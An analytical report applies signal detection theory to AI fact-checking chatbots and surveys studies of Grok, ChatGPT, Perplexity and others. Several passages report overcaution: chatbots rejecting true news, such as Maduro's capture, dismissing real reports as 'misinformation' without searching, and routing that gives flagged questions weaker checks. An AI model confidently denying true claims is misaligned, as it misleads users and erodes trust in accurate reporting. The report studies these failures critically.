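To turn β into a threshold, put zero midway between the two groups of claims. True claims then form a bell curve centered on d′/2 and false claims form one centered on −d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At any point x, dividing the height of the first curve by the height of the second gives a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

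c* = ln β / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for perception experiments. The table applies it to someone with a d′ of 1.05, the same as the unaided user's.

| Share of claims that are false | Cost of believing a falsehood, relative to rejecting a truth | c* | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
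| 5% | Equal | −2.80 | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 10 times | −0.61 | 87% | 53% |
| 20% | Equal | −1.32 | 97% | 79% |
| 20% | 10 times | 0.87 | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 70% | 30% |

In the first row, the user does best by believing virtually everything, because 95% of claims are true. The odds are 19 to 1 that a claim is true before the user reads it, and a vague sense that something sounds wrong is too weak to overturn them. Even a claim one standard deviation below the midpoint would be true about 87% of the time. With a neutral threshold, the user would make 300 mistakes per 1,000 claims, rejecting 285 true ones and accepting 15 false ones, compared with 50 mistakes from believing everything.

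The right amount of doubt depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so no single threshold suits everything a person reads. When 5% of claims are false, a neutral threshold is best if believing a falsehood is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a truth. That ratio may be reasonable for a claim that a herbal remedy can replace insulin. For other claims, doubt is the more dangerous mistake, as when someone dismisses a genuine recall of contaminated baby food.

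Better discernment also changes the best threshold. If the user's d′ rose to 3, with 5% of claims false and both kinds of error equally bad, c* would be about −0.98. The user would accept over 99% of true claims and only 30% of false ones. A user with weak discernment can reject most false claims only by also rejecting many true ones. This is a strong reason for an assistant to supply evidence about particular claims instead of general caution.

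People may not adjust their thresholds as far as they should. Locke and Robinson describe a task in which participants identified high and low tones and earned four times as much for a correct "high". The best threshold was about −0.4, but healthy participants averaged −0.13, which is closer to neutral. Locke and Robinson note that such underadjustment is common. If people judge news the same way, those who see mostly true claims will remain too doubtful.

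### The case for raising belief in reliable news

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) starts from the same imbalance between true and false news. It cites studies that put misinformation at 0.7% to 6% of Americans' online news, about 4% to 5% in France and about 1% in Germany. If a person sees 95 true items and 5 false ones, accepting one percentage point more of the true items adds 0.95 correct beliefs. Removing 0.95 false beliefs would require accepting 19 percentage points fewer of the false items.

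Acerbi and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 people who, on average, accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Their "global information score" is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, divided by the total number of items. They report that raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% improved the score as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. Their starting values imply that the increase would have to be about 1.6 percentage points rather than one, but that hardly weakens the argument.

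They also modeled indirect harm from false beliefs. In one version of the model, each piece of misinformation people accepted made them less willing to accept reliable news. In a second version, it made misinformation more common. Reliable news kept its advantage in the first version even when this effect was around a hundred times as strong as the corresponding benefit of accepting reliable news. In the second, it lost its advantage only when the effect reached about that strength.

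They recommend putting extra effort into increasing trust in reliable sources while keeping existing work against misinformation, which may be part of the reason misinformation is rare. One thing they suggest might help is a box beside a news story that explains who reported it and how. In several studies, these boxes made stories more credible to readers.

However, the score is a poor target in itself. Someone who believed everything would score 90, compared with 55.5 for the simulated population and 95 for someone who made no mistakes. The score shows which kind of error is more common, but it does little to reward learning to tell true from false.

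### When more doubt is justified

The score also counts every item equally, although a rare falsehood can do great harm. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a source that is right 90% of the time and spends the other 10% spreading misinformation about a minority group. Raising trust in this source would give its audience many more true beliefs than false ones, but it could also lead to discrimination and violence.

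Acerbi and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that a true item could counter each false one, so if a falsehood is very harmful to believe, the truth that counters it is very beneficial to accept. They add that much misinformation seems to have little effect on behavior. The first argument works only if people see the correction, and they may not when a rumor is new or circulates in a private group.

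Another objection is that outright falsehoods are a small part of the problem. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study by Allen, Watts and Rand that estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged vaccine-skeptical links. The unflagged links included a *Chicago Tribune* article, and one example of misleading content was a story about a rare case of a healthy young person dying after vaccination.

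This complicates the argument about reliable news, because a newspaper can report a death accurately and still leave readers with a false idea of the risk. Believing the report more firmly would not help them, and neither would doubting it, since the death happened. The inference that such deaths are common deserves doubt, but a threshold for accepting or rejecting the story does not address that inference.

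Estimates of how common misinformation is also vary with the definition. Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), a discussion between the psychologist Sander van der Linden and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, gives figures of 1% to 5% of news consumption for fake news and perhaps 20% to 30% for misleading content more broadly. Most of the studies behind the 5% figure counted news from unreliable outlets and left out people's own posts, group chats and memes. Acerbi and colleagues warn that the 5% figure also may not hold in the global south.

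Figures are much higher for social media posts about contested subjects. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports results from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts on public-interest topics, giving more weight to posts that more people saw. Misinformation made up about 20% on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and YouTube, and 2% on LinkedIn. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) reports a second measurement, using data from October 2025, in which TikTok's figure was about 25%. These percentages are consistent with the 5% because they leave out the sport, weather and celebrity news that make up much of an ordinary news diet. They are more relevant for someone reading health claims on TikTok. As the table shows, a fairly high threshold is best when 20% of claims are false and believing a false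 claim is ten times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

Easily made synthetic media could raise these proportions further. Science Feedback first measured AI-generated misinformation in its second round, so that round cannot show a trend. A larger number of fakes raises the best threshold, but fakes that are more convincing lower d′. While falsehoods remain a minority and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a lower d′ makes it even less worthwhile to reject claims on instinct. People would then need better evidence, such as where an image came from, more than extra suspicion.

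Finally, distrust of an unreliable source is correct. When the user knows a claim's source, the relevant share of false claims is that source's own. If 60% of an outlet's claims are false and the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold for the unaided user is about 0.39. Assistant A produced the same threshold in the earlier example, but there it made the user less accurate because half the claims were true. Lower trust in the media is therefore not necessarily harmful, and a survey can't show that it is unless it records which outlets people now trust less.

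People already seem to have some sense of how much to doubt different news sources. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings of them. They also suggest that low trust in news on social media may be partly a good thing, since that news may be less accurate on average.

Respected institutions can also earn distrust. Tay and colleagues mention scientific misconduct and mainstream coverage of Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. They add that a source can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. For example, a doctor who is good at diagnosing illness may comment on epidemiology without the expertise to do so. They accept that more trust in mainstream news would probably do good overall, especially where trust is low, but they want efforts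 to build trust to be accompanied by efforts to make sources more trustworthy.

### The claims people choose to check

People have more reason to ask a fact-checking assistant about a claim that surprised them, worried them or started an argument than about yesterday's football score. The claims they ask about are therefore likely to be false more often than the claims in their feeds.

Doubt alone could produce a large difference. Suppose the unaided user sees 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and checks every claim that falls below the midpoint of convincingness. That means checking 285 true claims and 35 false ones, so 11% of the questions concern falsehoods, more than double the share in the feed. If the user checks only claims at least one standard deviation below the midpoint, the share rises to about 21%. Most of the doubted claims are still true in both cases. (Figures for real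 queries appear in the section on confirming true claims.)

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd) reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven, which suggest that doubt prompts checking. Children who had heard false statements gathered more evidence before judging a claim on a new subject than children who had heard only true ones, and the more falsehoods they had heard, the more they checked. Adults also have other motives for checking. Someone who wants support in an argument may ask mainly about claims they already believe, which would change the mix of claims being checked.

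Users may overestimate how much of their news is false when they ask an assistant only about claims that look suspicious. If one in five of those claims turns out to be false, they could wrongly conclude that a fifth of all their news is false.

There is some evidence that people learn from proportions in this way. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants saw a news feed that was either mostly true or mostly false, and they made more and faster errors on the rarer kind of headline. *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024) found that the intuitions people formed in one feed carried over to new settings. However, the experiments by Altay and colleagues found no such effect on accuracy ratings, so it may depend on the task. Researchers assembled the feeds in all these experiments, so it is also unclear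 whether people would generalize in the same way from claims they chose to check themselves.

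## What mistakes do AI fact-checkers make?

AI fact-checkers sometimes repeat false claims and sometimes deny true ones. Several well-publicized tests can detect only the first mistake, because every question in them is based on a false claim. In one from August 2026, six chatbots failed to challenge the false claim in about 7% of their answers. How often models reject true claims varies widely. When four models judged genuine celebrity news without searching the web, one called about a fifth of it fake, while two rarely made this mistake.

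### How an assistant checks a claim

A current assistant with web search checks a claim in roughly four steps. It identifies the claim, decides whether to search, finds and weighs sources, and writes a verdict. A mistake at any step can lead it to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Identifying the claim to check can be difficult because a post may contain several. Users of the social network X often reply to a post by asking its chatbot, Grok, "is this true?" Suppose the post shows a real photograph of a flood with the wrong year in the caption. An assistant that checks only whether the photograph is real will accept a misleading post, while one that checks only the year may leave the user thinking there was no flood.

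*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts with Community Notes, which X users write and rate to add context to posts. Some posts that Grok judged true had a note calling them misleading. But 37.4% of those notes dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details, and did not dispute the central claim. In these cases, Grok and the note's writer could both be right about different parts of the post.

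The next step is deciding whether to search. Searching is expensive and slows the reply, so companies use automated routing to choose which questions need it, as the *Columbia Journalism Review* explains in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Without a search, the assistant has only what its model learned before a cutoff date. It may then deny something that has happened since, or confirm an outdated claim, such as one about who runs a company.

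A search can find only what people have published. Alyukov (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, examined why chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. This small study pointed to "data voids", subjects on which there is little credible information to find. It found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models by flooding the web. A data void can also lead an assistant to doubt a true story. If only one small newspaper has reported that a town closed a bridge, the assistant may take the lack of other reports as a sign that the story is false.

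Assistants do better when a human has already checked the claim. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Wack and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easier to refute, which could explain some of the gap. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok and a Gemini model answered some questions correctly by citing Full Fact's own articles.

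Grok has also made mistakes in wartime. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analyzed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. Its speed is a disadvantage here because a claim that is only minutes old will rarely have a published fact-check. Wack and Warren found that Grok's median reply came 59 seconds after the question.

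The assistant also has to judge which sources to trust. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Better evidence can reduce such errors. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled, but evidence selected by people helped, so part of the difficulty is finding good evidence.

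Finally, the written verdict can go beyond the evidence. Abu-Fadel cites a Washington University paper on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which about 11% of the summaries' factual claims had no support in the pages they cited. Some of those claims may be true, but a reader cannot confirm them by following the links. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. An assistant can also reject a true claim by calling it false when it has only failed to find confirmation.

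### Tests that contain only false claims

For the August 2026 test, researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The American broadcaster NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it, but Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot caught the false premise.

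According to Abu-Fadel, the chatbots debunked the narrative in about three quarters of their 180 answers and failed to challenge it in 12, or 6.7%. The other 33 or so presumably fell in between. Search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%. NPR counted a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of the ones where they appeared. Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

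The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that if three quarters of students did this well with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic". But all thirty questions rested on false claims, so a student or chatbot could have scored perfectly by answering "that didn't happen" every time.

The test therefore measures F, the share of false claims that the chatbots accept, but not H, the share of true claims they accept. Counting the 12 failures as acceptances makes F 6.7%. The table shows four assistants that would all get this score, and its last column gives their accuracy on news in which 5% of claims are false.

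| True claims accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy when 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.15 | −0.07 | 95% |
| 70% | 2.03 | 0.49 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 6.7% | 0 | 1.50 | 11% |

The first assistant would be an excellent guide to the news, while the last cannot tell true from false and would be wrong about almost everything its users read. The NPR test shows that chatbots seldom accept a false premise, but it cannot distinguish between these four assistants.

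NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) has the same limitation. In January 2026, it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The failure rate was lower in August, but that test used different chatbots and questions, so the lower rate does not prove progress.

### When a model mistakes news for rumor

On the morning of January 3, 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. The question had the same form as the one about the monastery, but its premise was true. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, *Wired* used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked the AI search service Perplexity.

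In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus recounts that when ChatGPT was asked about a real news event, it replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the confusion on such things as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also rejected the premise of the question and told the user that any such reports probably came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

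*Wired* called the errors expected behavior, because the ChatGPT version it used had no training data from after September 2024. CJR disagrees, noting that when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the errors more likely occurred because ChatGPT didn't search the web.

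A model that doesn't search has no record of events after its training cutoff. For older events, a missing record is good evidence against a claim. If American forces had captured a president in 1995, the training data would contain thousands of accounts of it, so a claim with no trace there is almost certainly false. For events after the cutoff, the record is missing whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio used to derive the best threshold is therefore 1, and the missing record doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

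The sudden capture of a head of state is unlikely, so suppose the model gives the claim a 1% chance. Without a search, it has no reason to change that estimate and the claim looks like a rumor, but the sound verdict at this point is "unsure". If the model searches and finds reports that would be 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, the chance rises to 99%. A search is therefore most valuable for surprising claims about recent events, which are also the claims that a model relying on memory will most readily dismiss.

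Perplexity's routing seems to have done the opposite. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer computing resources to it. If a system puts less effort into checking questions it flags as suspicious, startling news will get the weakest check.

CJR adds that confident errors like these may persuade users that someone has manipulated them. A user who believed such an error after reading an accurate report would stop believing the report and have a reason to distrust the outlet that published it.

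Both the models and the routing have changed since January, so the case is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of how often it happens now. It also casts a different light on the monastery question. A chatbot that had no record of the attack and did not search could have denied that premise too, and NPR would have counted its answer as a success. (Gemini evidently knew more, since it traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.)

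### Real stories that models take for gossip

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often models mistake real news for fake. Four models classified 1,421 articles about celebrities and private lives and 379 hard-news articles as real or fake. All the articles were real and came from a collection called GossipCop. The models could not search, so they had to rely on the text and what they had learned in training.

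DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the real entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. GPT-5.2 was more skeptical of both, at 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom rejected either kind and showed no meaningful difference between them, so the task doesn't make such errors unavoidable. (The much older ChatGPT 3.5 also had trouble with true headlines, as the next section describes.)

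A gossipy writing style does not explain the errors well. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek's rejection rate stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. Lai also examined the two models' explanations for 85 wrongful rejections. About a third treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, about a quarter treated entertainment journalism as an unreliable genre, and a few did both. The remaining third fitted neither pattern.

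In the first pattern, as in the Maduro error, the model treats a claim as false when it cannot confirm it. Lai's test may have encouraged this by allowing only the verdicts "real" and "fake", not "unsure".

Changing the prompt helped one model. Lai retested DeepSeek on the 249 real entertainment articles it had wrongly rejected, using both the original prompt and one describing it as a fact-checker specializing in entertainment news. Rerunning the original prompt reversed 94 of the verdicts, even though Lai had set the model's randomness to zero. Of the 155 articles rejected again, the new prompt corrected 77, about half. Because the verdicts were so unstable, some of those 77 might also have changed on another run with the original prompt.

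The same prompt did little for GPT-5.2. In a small pilot, it corrected 3 of 33 wrongful rejections but turned 7 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Plain reminders to consider whether a claim was verifiable did not reliably help either model.

Lai also checked whether the new prompt simply made DeepSeek more lenient, and it did not seem to. The model caught 53.9% of 347 fake entertainment articles with the new prompt and 51.3% with the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

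With the original prompt, DeepSeek rejected 17.5% of real entertainment articles and 51.3% of fake ones. The corresponding acceptance rates, 82.5% and 48.7%, give a d′ of about 0.97 and a c of about −0.45. Without search, its discernment was therefore no better than that of the unaided user in the earlier example, whose d′ was 1.05, and it leaned towards belief. Both rejection rates matter equally, because someone who looked only at the wrongful rejections would conclude that DeepSeek needed to be less skeptical, while someone who tested it only on fake articles would conclude that it needed to be more skeptical.

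### When professional fact-checkers disagree

To count mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, which they call the ground truth. They often use a professional fact-checker's verdict, but professionals do not always agree.

Renault, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests that users of X made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3, a model from that period, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, this 1.4-point difference is too small to mean much.

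An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and was less favorable to the AI systems. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Grok now looks closer to the fact-checkers partly because they agreed with each other less often in the later version.

It would be a mistake to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy. Suppose every verdict is either true or false, each fact-checker is right with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

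p² + (1 − p)² = 0.593

and p is about 0.72. A perfect assistant would agree with a fact-checker only when the fact-checker was right, which is 72% of the time. The test would mark the other 28% of its answers as errors. On the same assumptions, Grok-3's 57.9% would mean that it was right about 68% of the time. Real verdicts have more than two shades and experts can share mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why agreement with one person cannot approach 100%. A majority verdict of three such fact-checkers would be right about 80% of the time, which makes it a better standard.

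People and models can also have equal agreement rates but make different mistakes. An assistant could match the professionals' average while rejecting far more true claims than they do.

Much of the disagreement may concern partly true claims. In Stanford's test, models had to match one of six PolitiFact labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and choosing "Mostly True" instead of "Half True" is a much smaller error than calling a true claim false. Wack and Warren found a similar pattern when two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84% of all the replies, but on 99% of those that both classed as true or false. They were interpreting Grok's answers rather than checking facts, so this is only a hint about where fact-checkers disagree.

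*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), by contrast, states that fact-checkers from different organizations typically agree closely. Selection could explain much of the difference. Organizations can choose claims they are able to settle, while Renault and colleagues' fact-checkers could not. Most of the organizations' verdicts are also "false", and if two of them each called 90% of claims false, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

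Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search-based model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's 177 "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its 178 "false" ones. If Perplexity was always right, Grok rejected about 19% of the accurate posts in this group (36 of 185) and accepted about 16% of the inaccurate ones (28 of 170), so its mistakes were fairly balanced.

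Some of the apparent errors are probably Perplexity's own, and the calculation misses any mistakes that the two systems share. It also leaves out the posts that Grok rated "mixed". Perplexity gave a definite verdict on 167 of these and judged 100 accurate, so Grok hedged on more true claims than false ones.

How people access a model also affects its results, so an error rate measured one way may not apply to another. In the earlier version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its API, the interface for software developers, than as a bot replying on X. OpenAI similarly objected that Full Fact's test, which also used an API, did not reflect what ordinary ChatGPT users experience.

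Renault and colleagues also found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, but users from both parties were more likely to request checks of Republicans' posts.

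The pattern could arise with or without bias in the assistants. If 50% of the posts people ask about from one party are false, compared with 30% from the other, an even-handed assistant will reject a larger share of the first party's posts. Two companies' systems agree, so a quirk of either one is a less likely explanation, but both may have learned the same slant from similar training data. Comparing error rates for each party would be more informative. An assistant that wrongly rejected 20% of one party's true claims and 10% of the other's would be applying a double standard, even if the first party posted more falsehoods.

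## What happens to people's beliefs when an AI checks a claim?

People's beliefs tend to move towards the assistant's verdict, whether or not it is right. In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 identified 90% of false headlines but confirmed few true ones, and its checks left people no better at telling the two apart. In two experiments published in 2026, a chatbot with web search judged most headlines of both kinds correctly. People came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, but their trust moved the wrong way when the chatbot made a mistake.

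### The 2023 experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Half favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, while others said whether they would share it on social media. The researchers kept the two questions separate because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

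In both groups, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's check below every headline, and some could reveal the check by clicking a button. To produce the checks, the researchers told ChatGPT that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They saved the answers, so everyone who saw the check for a headline read the same text.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between participants who saw every check and the control group. A dash means the researchers reported no significant change. ChatGPT did not label any false headline as true.

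| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – | +11.09 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – | – |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 | – |
| False | False | 18 | – | – |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 | +9.77 |

ChatGPT gave no definite verdict on 65% of the true headlines and called 20% of them false. It often replied that the event could have happened but that it had no information on whether it did. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so its training data was less likely to cover them. A lack of training data on recent events also led ChatGPT to deny Maduro's capture.

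DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. It fell by 4.5 points among people who saw every check, but the 95% interval ran from a 10-point fall to a 0.9-point rise, so this could be chance. Among people who could choose whether to see the checks, it fell by only 0.3 points. Discernment in sharing changed by less than a point in both groups.

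#### Why accurate checks of false headlines didn't help

Because everyone judged the same 40 headlines, the change in discernment is a weighted sum of the changes in belief for each kind of verdict. The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false lowered average belief in true headlines by 0.20 × 12.75, or about 2.6 points. The two false headlines it was unsure about raised average belief in false ones by 0.10 × 9.12, or about 0.9 points. These six headlines therefore account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. The other 34 must account for the remaining point or so, even though ChatGPT judged 21 of them correctly.

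Most of those 21 were false headlines, and correctly calling them false had no clear effect on belief. Another group saw fact-checks written by people, and their discernment was 18 points higher than the control group's. Nearly all of that gain came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. This suggests that most of the available improvement in this experiment lay in confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did for only three out of 20.

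The human checks do not show that people trust humans more than AI. They were always right, whereas ChatGPT gave a clear and correct verdict on 21 of the 40 headlines. They also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, and the researchers collected this group's answers a year later, at the request of reviewers. (The section on wording and presentation covers a 2026 reanalysis that combines human and AI judgements.)

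The mix of true and false headlines also made ChatGPT's "false" verdicts more reliable than they would be if fewer headlines were false. Of its 22 "false" verdicts, 18 were right. If it made mistakes at the same rates on 1,000 ordinary news claims, 50 of them false, it would correctly call 45 claims false and wrongly reject 190 true ones, so only about a fifth of its "false" verdicts would be right.

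Of the 15 headlines this model marked "unsure", 13 were true, so a reader who knew this would have been right to become more confident in a headline with that verdict. But participants became significantly more confident only about the two false headlines, where the verdict misled them. With so few headlines, something peculiar to those two could explain the result. The 12.75-point fall is only slightly more reliable, because it is based on four headlines.

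#### People who chose to see the check

When the checks were optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, an average of 36.7 out of 40, and the other half opened an average of 7.5. DeVerna and colleagues compared people who opened the check for a headline with people who did not. Those who opened it were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false, and 17 points less likely to believe a true headline that ChatGPT had wrongly called false. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

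Participants chose whether to open a check, so those who opened one may have already differed from those who didn't in ways that explain why they believed more falsehoods. Someone who readily believes and shares headlines may also click more buttons. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some participants had already made up their minds and opened the check to confirm their view or to see whether the AI was wrong. The fairer comparison, between everyone who had the button and the control group, shows almost no difference in discernment.

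### A chatbot with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a live chatbot and a total of 705 Americans. The chatbot used GPT-5.1, searched the web and opened each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Participants had to ask at least one question about each headline and could ask as many as they liked.

The researchers made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of an AI fact-checker by restricting the news outlets each could search and instructing each to reflect one side's principles. Both versions also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. In the first study, 412 participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with each version, and rated them again. In the second, 293 participants picked one version and used it for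 all eight headlines.

The left-leaning version correctly judged 88% to 91% of true headlines, depending on the study, and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning version correctly judged 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
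|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot was right, trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell. A higher threshold for trusting headlines could not explain this alone, because it would lower trust in both. More extreme ratings could produce the same pattern, as in the model by Higham and colleagues, but they would not explain why trust moved the other way when the chatbot was wrong.

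Wrong verdicts misled people more about true headlines than about false ones. A true headline that the chatbot called false lost about as much trust as one it correctly called true gained. A false headline that it called true gained only about a quarter to half a point. He and colleagues report the size of these effects as Cliff's delta. A value of 0 means later ratings were as likely to be lower than earlier ones as higher, and 1 means every later rating was higher (or lower, where trust fell). For true headlines, it was 0.47 and 0.54 after right verdicts and 0.37 and 0.42 after wrong ones. For false headlines, it was 0.37 and 0.41 after right verdicts, but only 0.19 and 0.14 after wrong ones.

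A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, though not always significantly. In the second study, trust in true headlines rose slightly after this verdict. If a user asks about a true story and the assistant cannot confirm it, the user may end up doubting it.

#### Political distance

A chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. He and colleagues measured how far each participant's political leaning was from the leaning they perceived in the chatbot and from the side each headline favored. In the first study, distance from the chatbot mattered mainly when the headline was also politically distant. For those headlines, a correct "true" verdict raised trust less when the chatbot seemed politically far from the participant than when it seemed moderately distant (Cliff's delta 0.27).

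For example, a conservative would gain less trust in an accurate story that helped Democrats if the chatbot confirming it seemed very liberal. False headlines showed no such pattern. Otherwise, trust in true headlines rose only negligibly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, a difference of about 0.1.

In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Few people therefore used a chatbot they disagreed with, which left little evidence on the effect of political distance from the chatbot. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for false headlines that suited a participant's politics. However, their coefficient for political distance from the headline is positive, which would mean that trust fell less for headlines that did not suit a participant's politics. Participants may already have distrusted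 those headlines and so had less trust to lose.

#### The missing control group

Every participant used a chatbot, so the only comparison is between their ratings before and after the check. Some of the change could come from rating the same headline twice, or from participants guessing that the researchers wanted them to respond to the check. The verdicts also weren't assigned at random. Headlines that the chatbot got wrong were probably harder or stranger than the others, so people may have held weaker opinions about them. Even so, the verdicts probably caused much of the change, since ratings rose by 0.93 after one verdict and fell by 0.96 after another.

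The experiments also measured trust immediately afterward. They don't show whether it lasted or whether participants would judge the next headline better on their own, which a later section covers.

### Why the results differ

He and colleagues give three likely reasons why their chatbot helped when ChatGPT 3.5 had not. The earlier model was a general chatbot without web search, the earlier headlines varied more in age, and the earlier participants read saved answers instead of having a conversation.

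A rough calculation suggests how much the first reason matters. Suppose people respond to each kind of verdict as they did in He and colleagues' first study, but the chatbot gives verdicts in the proportions that ChatGPT 3.5 did. For true headlines, the average change in trust is

0.15 × 0.93 − 0.65 × 0.63 − 0.20 × 0.96 = −0.46

For false headlines, the same calculation gives −0.75. Trust falls for both kinds of headline, though more for false ones, so the older model would have made people considerably less trusting of accurate news. Now suppose the chatbot judges about 85% of true headlines and 90% of false ones correctly, and gets the rest wrong. Trust then rises by about 0.65 for true headlines and falls by 0.66 for false ones. Most of the improvement is on true headlines, because the older model was already good at spotting false ones.

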